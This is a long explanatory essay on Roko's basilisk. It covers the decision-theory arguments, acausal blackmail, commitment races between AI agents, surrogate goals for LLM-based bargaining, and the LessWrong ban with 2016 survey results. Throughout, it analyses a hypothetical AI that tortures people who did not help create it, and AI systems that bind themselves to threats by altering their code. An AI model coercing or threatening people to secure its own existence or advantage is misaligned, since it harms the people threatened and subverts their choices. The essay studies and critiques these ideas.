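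Roko agreed with him on that last point. They disagreed about whether an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated values would behave like a strict utilitarian. More than 150,000 people die every day, about 100 a minute, so if one more donation brought a death-preventing AI forward by a minute, it would save about 100 lives. To a strict utilitarian AI, which would only add up benefits and harms, this might justify the suffering of one ungenerous donor, at least if the suffering were short.

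But even this AI would look for the mildest punishment that worked, which would hardly be eternal torture. CEV is also not utilitarian by definition. It is supposed to give people what they would want on reflection, and very few people want a world where those who gave away half their income are in hell for not giving away the rest. People do approve of some deterrents, such as fines and prison, so a benevolent AI might conceivably punish someone, but it would still need a reason to think that the punishment deterred anyone.

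This objection works against Roko's original argument. Later versions, however, often drop the benevolence and imagine an AI that simply wants to exist and will torture whoever didn't help, so one can't object that it would be too nice to do it. But these versions also lack the particular design Roko had in mind and the particular institute that hoped to build it, which makes it much harder to say which AI is making the threat or what would satisfy it.

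### Pascal's wager and rival AIs

Many people have noticed that Roko's basilisk resembles Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century mathematician, argued that it is prudent to believe in God because a believer risks little and might gain eternal happiness. *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, a journal article, discusses thought experiments of this kind as implicit religion. RationalWiki advises its readers to replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer".

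Pascal's wager and Roko's basilisk both involve a modest sacrifice now to avoid an enormous punishment later, but the probabilities are rather different. Pascal's argument is supposed to work however small the chance that God exists. Roko later mentioned a figure of around 1 in 500 for the harm he feared, and most people would take a 1 in 500 chance of something terrible seriously if they believed the number.

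*Explaining Roko's Basilisk* notes another difference, that Pascal's wager is addressed to everyone while the basilisk threatens only people who know about it and believe it. Roko's AI punishes people only because the prospect of punishment makes them give, so it has no reason to punish people if the prospect doesn't move them. The size of the danger therefore depends partly on how people respond to it. In Pascal's wager the danger is the same whether or not anybody takes the bet, because Pascal's God doesn't send unbelievers to hell in order to raise the number of believers.

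The standard reply to Pascal is that there are many possible gods. Another god might reward honest doubt, or punish people who believe for selfish reasons, and someone who knows nothing about any of them has no reason to favour one bet over another. Similarly, an AI might punish people for helping one of its rivals. Suppose five laboratories are equally likely to build the AI that takes over, and each AI would punish anyone who hadn't given everything to its own makers. A donor who gives everything to one laboratory lowers the chance of punishment only from 100 percent to 80 percent.

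The reply is weaker here than against Pascal, because possible AIs are not all equally likely. An AI exists only if somebody builds it, so we should expect more AIs that are glad of their makers' help than AIs that resent it. The opposing threats therefore don't cancel exactly. Rivals still reduce how much each threat raises the probability of help, since a frightened donor may well give to the wrong laboratory or decide that giving is hopeless.

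### Could some version work on people?

Yudkowsky thought Roko's scenario was obviously wrong, but he considered the whole class of similar scenarios potentially dangerous. In 2014 he said there were further obstacles that he preferred not to discuss, in case somebody found a way around the ones he had described. The argument is therefore worth trying to repair, to see how much of it can be saved.

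One could start to repair the argument by noting that the formula may require very little. A superintelligent AI might be able to punish someone using almost none of its resources, and it might gain a great deal from existing a little sooner. Suppose it gains a million times as much from a person's help as it loses by punishing them, and hardly anyone helps either way. The threat is then worthwhile for the AI if it raises each person's chance of helping by about one in a million. It seems rash to insist that the link between what an AI would do and what people expect it to do is weaker than that.

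The link might also get stronger over time. The engineers who finish such a system will know far more about it than a donor did in 2010, and they might be slightly better than chance at guessing whether it would punish people who didn't help. In the example with Alice and Bob, if Alice helps whenever she judges Bob to be a punisher, and is equally reliable about both kinds of Bob, he should be a punisher once she is right more than about 52.4 percent of the time. Some people would certainly respond to a threat they believed. Roko reported that one person at the institute had terrible nightmares about it.

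This is a better argument than Roko's, and pointing out that nobody has the AI's source code doesn't fully answer it. But when the required effect is so small, we also have to ask whether the threat would help or hurt the project. Suppose that out of every 100,000 people, the threat wins over one and turns two against the project. The AI then gets less help than if it had been known to be forgiving, even if punishment uses none of its resources. Roko himself reacted to his argument by asking people to build something else. He may not be typical, but an AI deciding whether threats had been worthwhile would have to include his reaction.

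Better-informed people are also better able to avoid the danger. An engineer who can read an AI's code well enough to see that it will torture her can usually decline to finish it, which is what Yudkowsky said he would do. If she can read the code but can't stop others from running it, she is in something like Alice's position. But if the AI is going to exist whatever she does, her help is worth much less to it, and the left side of the formula shrinks again.

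So a version that works on people would need a target who knows the AI well, whose help makes a real difference to it, who can't prevent it, and who would give in to the threat. An agent that predictably refuses threats makes *p* and *q* equal, however well it knows the threatener. Whether an agent can refuse threats and still accept distant trades is a separate problem. Nobody has described a real person who meets these conditions, so although the possibility is coherent, it gives no one a reason to change their donations.

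### Is this a belief in backward causation?

In Roko's scenario, the AI punishes people only after it exists, and it punishes either people who are alive at the time or copies it has made. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes the AI as "reaching back" into its past to punish people, which wrongly suggests backward causation.

Alice's reasoning is causal throughout. She thinks leaving Bob nothing will cause him to punish her later, just as a tax evader thinks hiding income may cause a fine. A CDT agent in her place would pay Bob if it had his code and was sure he would exist. Alice doesn't have to accept Yudkowsky's decision theory for the threat to apply to her. She only has to think that Bob follows it or something like it. *Explaining Roko's Basilisk*, by contrast, says the threat applies only to people who accept several very specific ideas, including one that Yudkowsky invented.

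Only Bob needs an unusual decision theory. He knows that Alice's choice is over and that punishing her won't change it. Yudkowsky likewise rules out any physical influence of the punishment on the past. But Bob must accept that if his decision procedure had returned "let it go", Alice would have been less likely to help, because she had worked out what it would return. An FDT agent accepts the same kind of conditional about the predictor in Newcomb's problem. Bob's conditional is true only if Alice can predict him.

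If Alice refuses, Bob must punish her even though he knows the threat has failed. He is like the agent who sees that the box is full and still leaves the $1,000 on the table, except that the agent gets a million dollars and Bob gets nothing. His behaviour may seem pointless or cruel, but he doesn't expect it to change what Alice did.

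## Blackmail: can an agent accept distant trades and refuse distant threats?

An agent trades with a partner it can't reach because of what its model of that partner implies. A model of a distant threatener might give it an equally good reason to submit. In his first comment on Roko's post, Yudkowsky claimed there was an "obvious equilibrium" in which an agent makes every positive acausal trade and ignores every attempt at acausal blackmail. He admitted that nobody had proved this formally, and that a proof would have to wait for a more developed version of his timeless decision theory.

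By 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares were listing resistance to extortion as an advantage of FDT. Their evidence comes from ordinary blackmail, in which the target receives a letter.

### Ordinary blackmail

They imagine a blackmailer with information that would incriminate both her and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running. Because publication would hurt her too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay.

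CDT and EDT agents pay when the letter arrives, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she can safely blackmail them. Both would gladly pay for a chance to commit to refusing before she made her prediction. An FDT agent refuses without committing in advance, for the same reason that it leaves the $1,000 behind when it can see the million. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, she never sends it a letter.

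Now suppose that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay 0.09 percent of the time. A policy of paying always costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs on average

0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

The FDT agent still refuses, even after it has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake. But if her error rate is above 0.1 percent, a policy of paying costs less, so the agent pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 percent as an example of a rate at which it pays, which must be a misprint.) FDT therefore has no general rule against paying blackmailers.

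The blackmailer's own risk also protects the target. She gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if it doesn't, so she needs to be more than 99.9 percent sure of payment before she starts the program. If she lost nothing by publishing, she could threaten everyone without predicting anything.

### One dollar to avoid ruin

Schwarz imagines an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He thinks you would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because blackmailers tend to leave refusers alone, but he can't see how that matters to someone who is already being blackmailed. "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes. He specifies that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing won't deter anyone in future.

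FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer is a very reliable predictor. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only if she mistakes a refuser for a payer less than once in a million times. If she does so once in 10,000 times, refusing costs $100 on average, and an FDT agent pays the dollar. FDT and Schwarz would therefore agree about any blackmailer a person is likely to meet. This doesn't answer his objection, because he can stipulate a better predictor, but it makes FDT's practical advice less alarming.

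A comment under his post quotes a LessWrong user who thinks the person holding the letter might be only a hypothetical version of the target. If so, refusing would ensure that the real target never receives a letter. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The LessWrong user's argument resembles the simulation defence of taking the box with the bomb, and it fails in the same way if the blackmailer predicts without simulating anyone.

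Schwarz concedes that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. Whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on whom we compare. Among people who already have the letter, those who follow CDT lose a dollar and those who follow FDT lose everything. Over a lifetime, agents known to follow FDT receive fewer letters. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent might reasonably care about the lifetime comparison. He thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however the agent got into them, but he says he can't prove that either.

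He also has a counterexample in which FDT seems to bring no such lifetime advantage. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore recommends having children. A CDT agent in his position has none and is happier. A defender could count each generation's existence, which these men value, as a benefit of the policy, but each man already exists when he has to choose.

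### Pride instead of a new theory

Schwarz would rather keep CDT and change what the agent wants. In his version of the blackmail case, Stormy has found out about Donald's indiscretion, and both will suffer if he exposes her instead of paying. If Donald is so proud that he would rather ruin them both than pay, then under CDT he should refuse. Stormy can foresee this as easily as she could foresee an FDT agent's refusal, so she leaves him alone. Schwarz suggests that evolution may have dealt with such situations by giving people such feelings, an idea he credits to Skyrms and the philosopher Simon Blackburn.

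He would also build agents that care what happens to others. This makes cooperation rational for the twin prisoners, but it doesn't help Donald. Stormy would also suffer from the exposure, so caring about her would give Donald another reason to pay.

In the case with the computer program, a CDT agent refuses only if its pride is so strong that submitting feels at least as bad as losing another $999,000. The same agent would let itself be ruined, or very nearly, rather than pay Schwarz's one dollar. Schwarz can say that this agent, unlike a selfish follower of FDT, gets something it wants in return for its ruin. But its pride doesn't depend on how the blackmailer chose her target, so it also refuses a blackmailer whose predictions are poor, whom an FDT agent would pay.

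### The termite letter

The letter about termites, which Levinstein and Soares use against EDT, works differently. It arrives only if either the house has no termites and the owner will pay the predictor $1,000, or the house has termites and the owner will not pay. Neither Levinstein and Soares nor Yudkowsky and Soares give a probability for the termites. If it is 1 percent, and the predictor is never wrong, the two policies compare as follows:

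| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on receiving the letter | Letter comes, lose $1,000 | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse on receiving the letter | No letter, lose nothing | Letter comes, lose $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Termites cost $10,000 on average under either policy. The policy of paying costs another $990 on average, because the predictor collects $1,000 from 99 percent of the owners who follow it.

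An EDT agent pays anyway, because it chooses after the letter has arrived, when paying is a sure sign that it has lost only $1,000 and refusing is a sure sign that it has lost $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that even perfect self-knowledge doesn't help here, though some defenders of EDT say that an agent who knows its own motives well enough can safely smoke in the smoking lesion problem. An EDT agent that chose its policy before the letter came, as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, would compare the two totals in the table and refuse.

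CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. The CDT agent reasons that paying won't remove any termites, so it would end up $1,000 poorer by paying, whatever the chance of termites. The FDT agent compares the two policies and finds that paying is $990 worse.

Suppose a CDT agent and an FDT agent have each received the letter, refused to pay, and found termites. The CDT agent thinks that if it had paid, the letter would still have come, the termites would still have been there, and it would have lost another $1,000. In that hypothetical, the predictor has made a mistake. The FDT agent thinks that if it had paid, the termites would still have been there, but the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter. The two agents have much the same beliefs about the actual world. Both think that the house has termites, that the predictor doesn't make mistakes, and that paying has no effect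 on the termites.

This case is a good test of EDT but a poor test of whether FDT agents resist threats, because the predictor doesn't threaten to do anything. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version in which the agent is an AI that trades shares and the letter comes from a researcher who has its source code. The AI thinks there is a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, so its expected loss is $600,000, and paying the researcher would not reduce it.

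### Threateners who ignore the answer

In the case with the computer program, the FDT agent refuses because refusing makes a threat much less likely. Let *s* be the chance that someone blackmails the agent if its policy is to pay, and let *r* be the chance if its policy is to refuse. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 at stake, refusing is the better policy if

r × $1,000,000 < s × $1,000

so *r* must be less than a thousandth of *s*. Suppose that one blackmailer in 500 threatens people whether or not they will pay, and that the other 499 predict perfectly and threaten only payers. If the agent can't tell them apart, *r* is one five-hundredth of *s*, and an FDT agent pays them all.

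If the agent could recognise the hard-liner, it might pay her and refuse the rest. But the others would then have a reason to become hard-liners too. Whether FDT recommends paying them depends on why they changed. If they changed because they foresaw that the agent would give in to hard-liners, its policy still attracts the threats, and it should refuse. If they would have become hard-liners anyway, it should pay.

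Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It often spreads without any forecast of who will pay, so one victim's refusal does nothing to prevent the attack. An FDT agent would therefore pay if the files were worth more than the ransom and it expected to get them back. It would refuse if so many other victims were deciding by the same function that their joint refusal would make the crime unprofitable.

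Yudkowsky and Soares claim, more carefully, that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. They know of no counterexample, but they have no formal definition of fairness. For instance, someone could punish anybody who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent, and that agent would always lose. This rule seems unfair even though it is stated only in terms of actions. Schwarz doubts that fairness can be tested without assuming FDT's own view of what an outcome depends on.

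Blackmail by a hard-liner seems to be a fair problem by this informal standard, since she treats everyone who refuses in the same way. FDT and CDT agents both pay her. The FDT agent therefore fails to resist extortion, but it does no worse than the CDT agent, so the case doesn't contradict the claim about fair problems.

### Threat or offer?

To accept trades and refuse threats, an agent must also be able to tell them apart. In an example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500. She will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Bob ends up with $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he refuses.

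Now suppose that a fault in the bank's computer is about to wipe out Bob's savings, and Alice offers to repair it for $1,000. Bob again has $9,000 if he pays and nothing if he doesn't, but most people would call the first proposal a threat and the second an offer. The difference is what would have happened if Alice had made no proposal. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong post, argues that payoffs alone don't reveal this default. Without a default, someone could describe not blowing up your car as a charitable gift.

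One possible baseline is what Alice would do if she thought Bob couldn't respond to incentives. She wouldn't spend $500 to destroy his money for no reason, so the button is a threat. She wouldn't repair the computer either, so the repair is an offer. But Alice could evade this definition by coming to enjoy destroying Bob's money. She would then press the button by default, and her demand for $1,000 would count as an offer not to press it.

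We could instead call Alice's proposal a threat if Bob is better off when she knows he will refuse, and an offer if he is worse off. If she threatens only people who will pay, Bob keeps $10,000 when she knows he will refuse and has $9,000 when she knows he will pay, so her proposal is a threat. If the computer needs repairing, he loses everything when she knows he will refuse, so her proposal is an offer. This definition suits FDT because an FDT agent makes the same comparison when it chooses its policy. But it also counts a hard-liner's threat as an offer, since she destroys Bob's money even when she knows he will refuse. On this definition, FDT agents refuse all threats, but only because it excludes the threats they would give in to.

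Changing the agent's values doesn't avoid the difficulty. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers an AI that publicly makes itself hate giving in to blackmail, much like Schwarz's proud CDT agent. The AI might still want to bribe some of its enemies to become its allies. Its designers would need a definition that covered blackmail but not bribes, and according to the paper, blackmail is hard to define.

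*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* suggests that "blackmail" may just be our name for a proposal when our intuition tells us not to cooperate. If so, the advice never to respond to blackmail relies mostly on that intuition to decide which proposals to refuse. Human societies also have conventions about which threats are legitimate, and the essay with Alice's button mentions criminal prosecution as an example. Critch's norm of respecting boundaries could supply a similar convention for distant civilisations, but only if they agreed about where the boundaries were.

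### Who commits first?

Even if Alice and Bob agree about what counts as a threat, they may not agree about which of them should back down. Suppose that Alice can bind herself to press the button if Bob doesn't pay, and that Bob can settle in advance how he will respond:

| | Bob pays if threatened | Bob refuses if threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Alice binds herself | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |
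| Alice leaves Bob alone | $10,000 each | $10,000 each |

If Bob is going to refuse, Alice should leave him alone, and he then has no reason to change his policy. If Alice is going to bind herself whatever happens, Bob should pay, and she then has no reason to change hers. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria because neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Yudkowsky's 2010 equilibrium resembles the first, but the second is just as stable.

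Letting the players read each other's source code would not necessarily protect Bob, even though Alice could then see whether he would refuse. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) contains a theorem about two-player games in which each side submits a program that can read the other's code. If the players may submit programs that ignore what they read and always do the same thing, every equilibrium of the original game in which the players choose definite actions is still an equilibrium. If Alice's program always makes the threat, Bob's program can do no better than pay, and if Bob's program always pays, Alice's can do no better than threaten him.

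The theorem implies that mutual transparency isn't enough to rule out successful blackmail. It doesn't imply that Bob will pay, because refusing is also an equilibrium, and some further principle of rationality might select that one. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which briefly surveys work on such games, also reports unstable and counterintuitive outcomes even when all the players can read each other's code.

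Each player would therefore like to set the policy that the other has to accept. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), a researcher known for his forecasts about AI, describes this contest in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that care only about the consequences of their actions, and not about how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. When two of them play Chicken, in which drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, the first to throw out their steering wheel wins.

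Which agent commits "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not necessarily on which commits earlier in time. If Bob settles his policy before he has thought about Alice's, she has to adapt to him. An agent that chooses a policy for every possible observation makes many commitments at once, which helps it resist threats but also gives it a reason to choose before it knows much. If Alice and Bob both hurry, she may commit to pressing the button while he commits to refusing, which leaves her with $9,500 and him with nothing.

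Good intentions don't prevent this. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies, but define bullying differently. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution gives, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution instead. Suppose they have $100 to divide, and the second has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about $67 for the first and $33 for the second. If each has committed itself to the standard that favours it, each will regard the other's demand as bullying and punish it.

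One objection is that any agent clever enough to be dangerous would see this coming. Kokotajlo answers that agents would do better as a group if they thought for longer, but each gains by committing sooner, so they may commit while still rather foolish. Another objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that an AI could bind itself just by altering its code, that others might find it easier to believe and harder to retaliate against, and that it might care less about its reputation. He isn't certain that the problem is serious. A LessWrong post from April 2025 takes the opposite view in its title, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence).

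Some researchers try to make failed threats less harmful rather than prevent all threats. The survey mentions work by Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer on "safe Pareto improvements", restrictions on what agents may commit to that are guaranteed to leave no party worse off. A related idea is to give an agent a surrogate goal, which is to protect something harmless to lose as if it were valuable. If Bob cared as much about a worthless token as he does about his $10,000, Alice could threaten the token instead. He would pay just as often, but if they failed to agree, only the token would be lost. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies this idea to agents built on large language models, in scenarios that include ordinary threats, threats to the surrogate, and pointless threats.

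### Threats from a distance

The target of acausal blackmail receives no message, so it has to work out for itself that the threat exists. Suppose agent A is willing to give 10 units to a distant partner in return for 30, provided the partner gives only if A does. Another distant agent, C, wants A to give up 10 units for C's benefit, and can do something A would find as bad as losing 30. If C predicts perfectly and punishes only refusers it expected to submit, A loses nothing by refusing, but if C punishes every refuser, A loses 30 by refusing and only 10 by submitting.

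A can coherently have a policy of trading with the partner and refusing C. Both decisions follow from asking how the other agent would respond to A's policy. But if C is less accurate, whether A should refuse depends on *r*, the chance that C would punish A if A's policy were to refuse. Suppose that C would certainly target A if A's policy were to submit. Refusing is then better if 30*r* is less than 10, which means *r* is below one third. A has never observed C, so it has to estimate *r* from its model of C, just as it has to estimate whether a distant partner would reciprocate.

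Yudkowsky's 2010 comment also gave a second defence, which was to avoid thinking about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to blackmail. That protects A without requiring it to define a threat or commit first. But A can't trade with a distant agent it refuses to model, and it may not know whether a particular agent is a partner or a blackmailer until it has modelled that agent in detail. Yudkowsky suggested that people leave any acausal trade worth making to a friendly AI, which could perhaps also cancel out whatever a genuine blackmailer hoped to gain.

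## What readers of the basilisk came to believe

In the comment where he advised LessWrong's readers about distant blackmailers, Yudkowsky also announced that he was banning Roko's post, partly to spare people nightmares and partly so that distant superintelligences would have no motive to carry out their threats. Within four hours he had deleted the post and all the comments under it, according to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*.

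Many outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's users believed a future AI might torture them. There is some evidence on whether these few thousand people did believe this.

### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky wrote in his deletion notice that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". He added that this would justify removing it even if everything in it was false, "which is hopefully the case". The anthropologist Beth Singler opens *dont read this post* (2016), a conference abstract about the episode, with this notice.

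Yudkowsky later said on Reddit that he had never thought Roko might be right. He was shocked that Roko had promptly published an idea that he thought would get its readers tortured. Yudkowsky worried about the wider class of similar ideas. None of them could do a reader any good, so he saw no reason to keep the post, however unlikely the danger.

This is consistent with Yudkowsky's 2010 comments, but nobody could have worked it out from them. He had told readers that Roko had potentially given superintelligences an increased motive to do "extremely evil things", and he had used the word "hopefully", which people don't usually use about a claim they are sure is false. He concedes that he should have said clearly that he didn't think Roko was right, and he has called removing the post "a huge mistake".

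The ban lasted more than five years. Moderators removed comments on the subject, including many arguments against the basilisk, so people who were worried about it had trouble finding rebuttals. One user protested by threatening to email right-wing bloggers whenever a moderator censored a post, hoping to provoke harmful regulation that would make a global catastrophe slightly more likely. Yudkowsky didn't give in. He joined an uncensored discussion on Reddit after about two and a half years, and LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

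### How the story spread

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that the site had to censor it. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote, apparently relying on Yudkowsky's comments. LessWrong's users couldn't respond on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source on the episode for several years.

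RationalWiki's separate article on the basilisk is more careful. It accepts that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorses the argument, but claims that they endorse almost all of its premises and that some users take it quite seriously. To support the claim about premises, it mostly cites Yudkowsky's essays, which are a poor guide to what his readers think. For example, he considers the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics obviously true, but in LessWrong's 2023 survey, the 428 people who estimated its probability gave a median of 50 percent.

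In July 2014 David Auerbach's Slate article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" brought the story to a much larger audience. Auerbach wrote that people who had committed themselves to timeless decision theory would make the blackmail more likely by thinking about it, and that at least some LessWrong members accepted everything that commitment required. He didn't claim that LessWrong's users expected the basilisk to appear. He also repeated a friend's suggestion that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

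*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, a LessWrong post written when the ban ended, objects that Auerbach never established how many users believed in the basilisk, if any did. Other commenters had promptly rejected Roko's main points in 2010. The post also challenges the widespread claim that people used the argument to raise money, which websites had repeated from one another without naming anyone who had done so.

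The objection about numbers is fair, but the commenters were not unanimous. According to RationalWiki, some complained that Roko had put them in greater danger by making them read his post. In 2013 Michael Anissimov, a former advocacy director of Yudkowsky's institute, wrote that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. So at least a few people took it seriously, and the dispute is about how typical they were.

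### The 2016 survey

The best evidence comes from a survey of LessWrong's readers and of the related blogs and groups to which many of them had moved. It ran from 24 March to 1 May 2016 and drew 3,083 respondents, according to *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* (2016), whose author posted as Ingres. Ingres included a whole section on the basilisk because one or two questions would have left too much room for speculation. Many people skipped questions or gave up before the end, so the number of answers varies:

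| Question | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you know what Roko's basilisk is? | 2,077 | Yes 73.2%; only heard of it 7.6%; no 19.2% |
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 1,469 | Yes 5.1%; yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons 23.1%; no 71.8% |
| Have you ever felt any anxiety about it? | 1,606 | Yes 8.8%; yes, but I worry about everything 11.8%; no 79.4% |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 1,611 | Yes 1.8%; yes, but I worry about everything 3.7%; no 94.5% |

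Seventy-five people (5.1 percent) called the argument correct, more than Ingres had expected. Eight of them said they didn't know what the basilisk was, so their answers can't have meant much. Others may have been joking, since a few percent of people will agree with almost anything in a survey. Ingres regretted not checking for this by asking whether Barack Obama is a hippopotamus. The 2023 survey did ask how probable that was, and only two of 513 people were practically certain of it. Joking therefore probably doesn't explain all 75 answers, although the two surveys had different respondents and asked their questions differently.

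Some believers may also have kept quiet. Eight people declined to say whether they had heard of the basilisk but answered the question after the basilisk section. Ingres couldn't rule out that others had lied, but doubted it, having never met a LessWrong user who thought the argument was correct.

Even a sincere "yes" is ambiguous, because a reader could agree with Roko that nobody should build an AI of this kind and still not expect anyone to be punished. Another question asked whether thought experiments like the basilisk are dangerous, and about 36 of the 75 said they are, for reasons of decision theory. This group comes closest to the people Auerbach described and makes up about 2.5 percent of those who gave an opinion on the argument.

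More people worried about such ideas in general than accepted Roko's argument. Of the roughly 1,500 who answered the question about danger, 13 percent gave decision theory as a reason, either alone or with social reasons such as use by a cult. Most of them must have rejected Roko's argument or accepted it only with reservations, which is roughly Yudkowsky's position. Almost 17 percent thought the danger was that these thought experiments make everyone involved look foolish.

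### How long did they worry?

Respondents also gave the longest time they had ever spent worrying about the basilisk. Of 1,518 people, 714 said they had never worried about it, and 711 had worried for an hour or less. The other 93 had worried for longer, including 13 who had worried for a month or more. Four of those 13 had worried for years.

Ingres wrote that 93.8 percent of the people who had worried did so for no more than an hour, but that percentage includes the 714 who had never worried. Without them it is 88 percent. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent, because 804 people reported spending some time worrying but only 331 reported ever feeling anxious. Perhaps many of the 804 counted time spent thinking about the argument as worrying.

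Respondents with autism were more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but anxiety disorders and obsessive-compulsive disorder raised the chances much more. The remark that Auerbach quoted therefore had some basis, but it named the wrong condition and confused anxiety about the basilisk with belief in it.

Donations are a rough test of belief, since Roko's AI would punish people for keeping any of their disposable income. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have given money to Yudkowsky's organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But their gifts came to only $6,601, about 5 percent of the total, which was roughly their share of the sample. People who had worried about the basilisk were also twice as likely to have donated, and their most common gift was $10.

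Someone who expected to be tortured for giving too little would presumably give more than $10. Ingres suspected that most people who can worry about the basilisk already worry about AI and donate for that reason. The survey can't confirm this, and a single false report of a large donation could have changed the totals.

### One-boxers and believers

If accepting this style of decision theory led people to accept the basilisk, belief in it should have been common on LessWrong. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that in the site's 2012 survey, 726 people (61.4 percent) chose one box in Newcomb's problem and 78 (6.6 percent) chose two. The rest were unsure, didn't understand the problem or didn't answer, so 90 percent of those who made a choice took one box. In a separate poll of LessWrong users by the post's author, 77 percent of respondents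 were at least 80 percent sure of one-boxing.

Four years later, 5.1 percent called Roko's argument correct. Another 23.1 percent called it correct but thought its conclusions didn't apply, for a total of only 28 percent. The comparison is loose, since the surveys drew on different people and an EDT agent also takes one box, but the gap is so wide that most one-boxers almost certainly rejected the basilisk.

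The respondents in 2016 chose to take part, so their answers can't be generalized to everyone who read Roko's post. Many of them had only loose ties to the community. Only 13.4 percent of those who answered a question about their reading were regular readers of LessWrong, while 63.7 percent regularly read the blog Slate Star Codex. The survey also came almost six years after the post, and the people the post had frightened most might have left by then, as Roko had.

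The basilisk questions also didn't cover the stranger beliefs that critics attribute to followers of FDT, such as the belief that a choice can affect the past or alter a mathematical fact. The survey is decent evidence that few respondents accepted Roko's argument, but it doesn't show how many held one of those stranger beliefs for some other reason.

### Distress

The survey's small numbers are consistent with the reports of serious distress. Roko's colleague had nightmares, and worried LessWrong readers emailed RationalWiki's editors for help because almost nobody else was discussing the subject. RationalWiki's article still has a section for such readers, which goes through the objections and suggests seeing a therapist if the anxiety persists.

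The editor who started that article described these emails in reply to a LessWrong comment that begins *Out of curiosity, what is the fraction of LW posters that believes*. The readers were obsessed with the basilisk even though they knew it was a silly idea. The editor wrote the article because there were too many readers to answer one by one, and had received no such emails since. This suggests that discussing the argument publicly helped more than the ban did, though the readers might have stopped writing just because they had an article to read.

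Another user in the same thread had felt something similar, though much milder, when reading the description of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. This user had always thought hell very unlikely to exist, but while reading felt as if the probability had gone up. People can evidently be frightened by a punishment they don't believe in, so readers could have been frightened by Roko's post without accepting its decision theory. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* recalls one person who was "hideously upset" and describes him as emotional and prone to anxiety and obsession.

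Roko himself seems to have taken the argument seriously, and he is the clearest known example of someone who did. After Yudkowsky's reprimand, he deleted all his posts and comments and left the site. He came back briefly a few months later to say he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas, or even seen the link that first got him thinking about superintelligent machines. He regretted learning ways to do himself so much harm through a moment's inattention, and he still thought there was a real chance that the harm would happen. By 2020 he had changed his mind, and argued that the many-gods reply to Pascal's wager also defeats the basilisk.

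### Singler's reading

Singler, then at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, interprets the episode as implicit religion, meaning roughly that people who consider themselves secular are thinking in religious patterns. In *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2017), she traces the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments and examines the community's reaction. She also describes how people came to expect the Singularity, the arrival of superintelligent AI, to be a being with a will of its own. She finds this significant because the community prides itself on rationality and looks down on religion. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Redux*, an essay about the basilisk, she says it is interesting to see this in an "explicitly secular community".

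Her sources on the episode are public documents, including Roko's post, Yudkowsky's comments, Reddit threads, blog posts, the Slate article, and the accounts on RationalWiki and LessWrong's own wiki. She doesn't cite the 2016 survey. Such documents are good evidence of how people told the story, and their story of an all-powerful judge who punishes those who knew and did too little does sound like a sermon. They are weaker evidence of what most readers believed, because people who weren't troubled by Roko's post had little reason to write about it.

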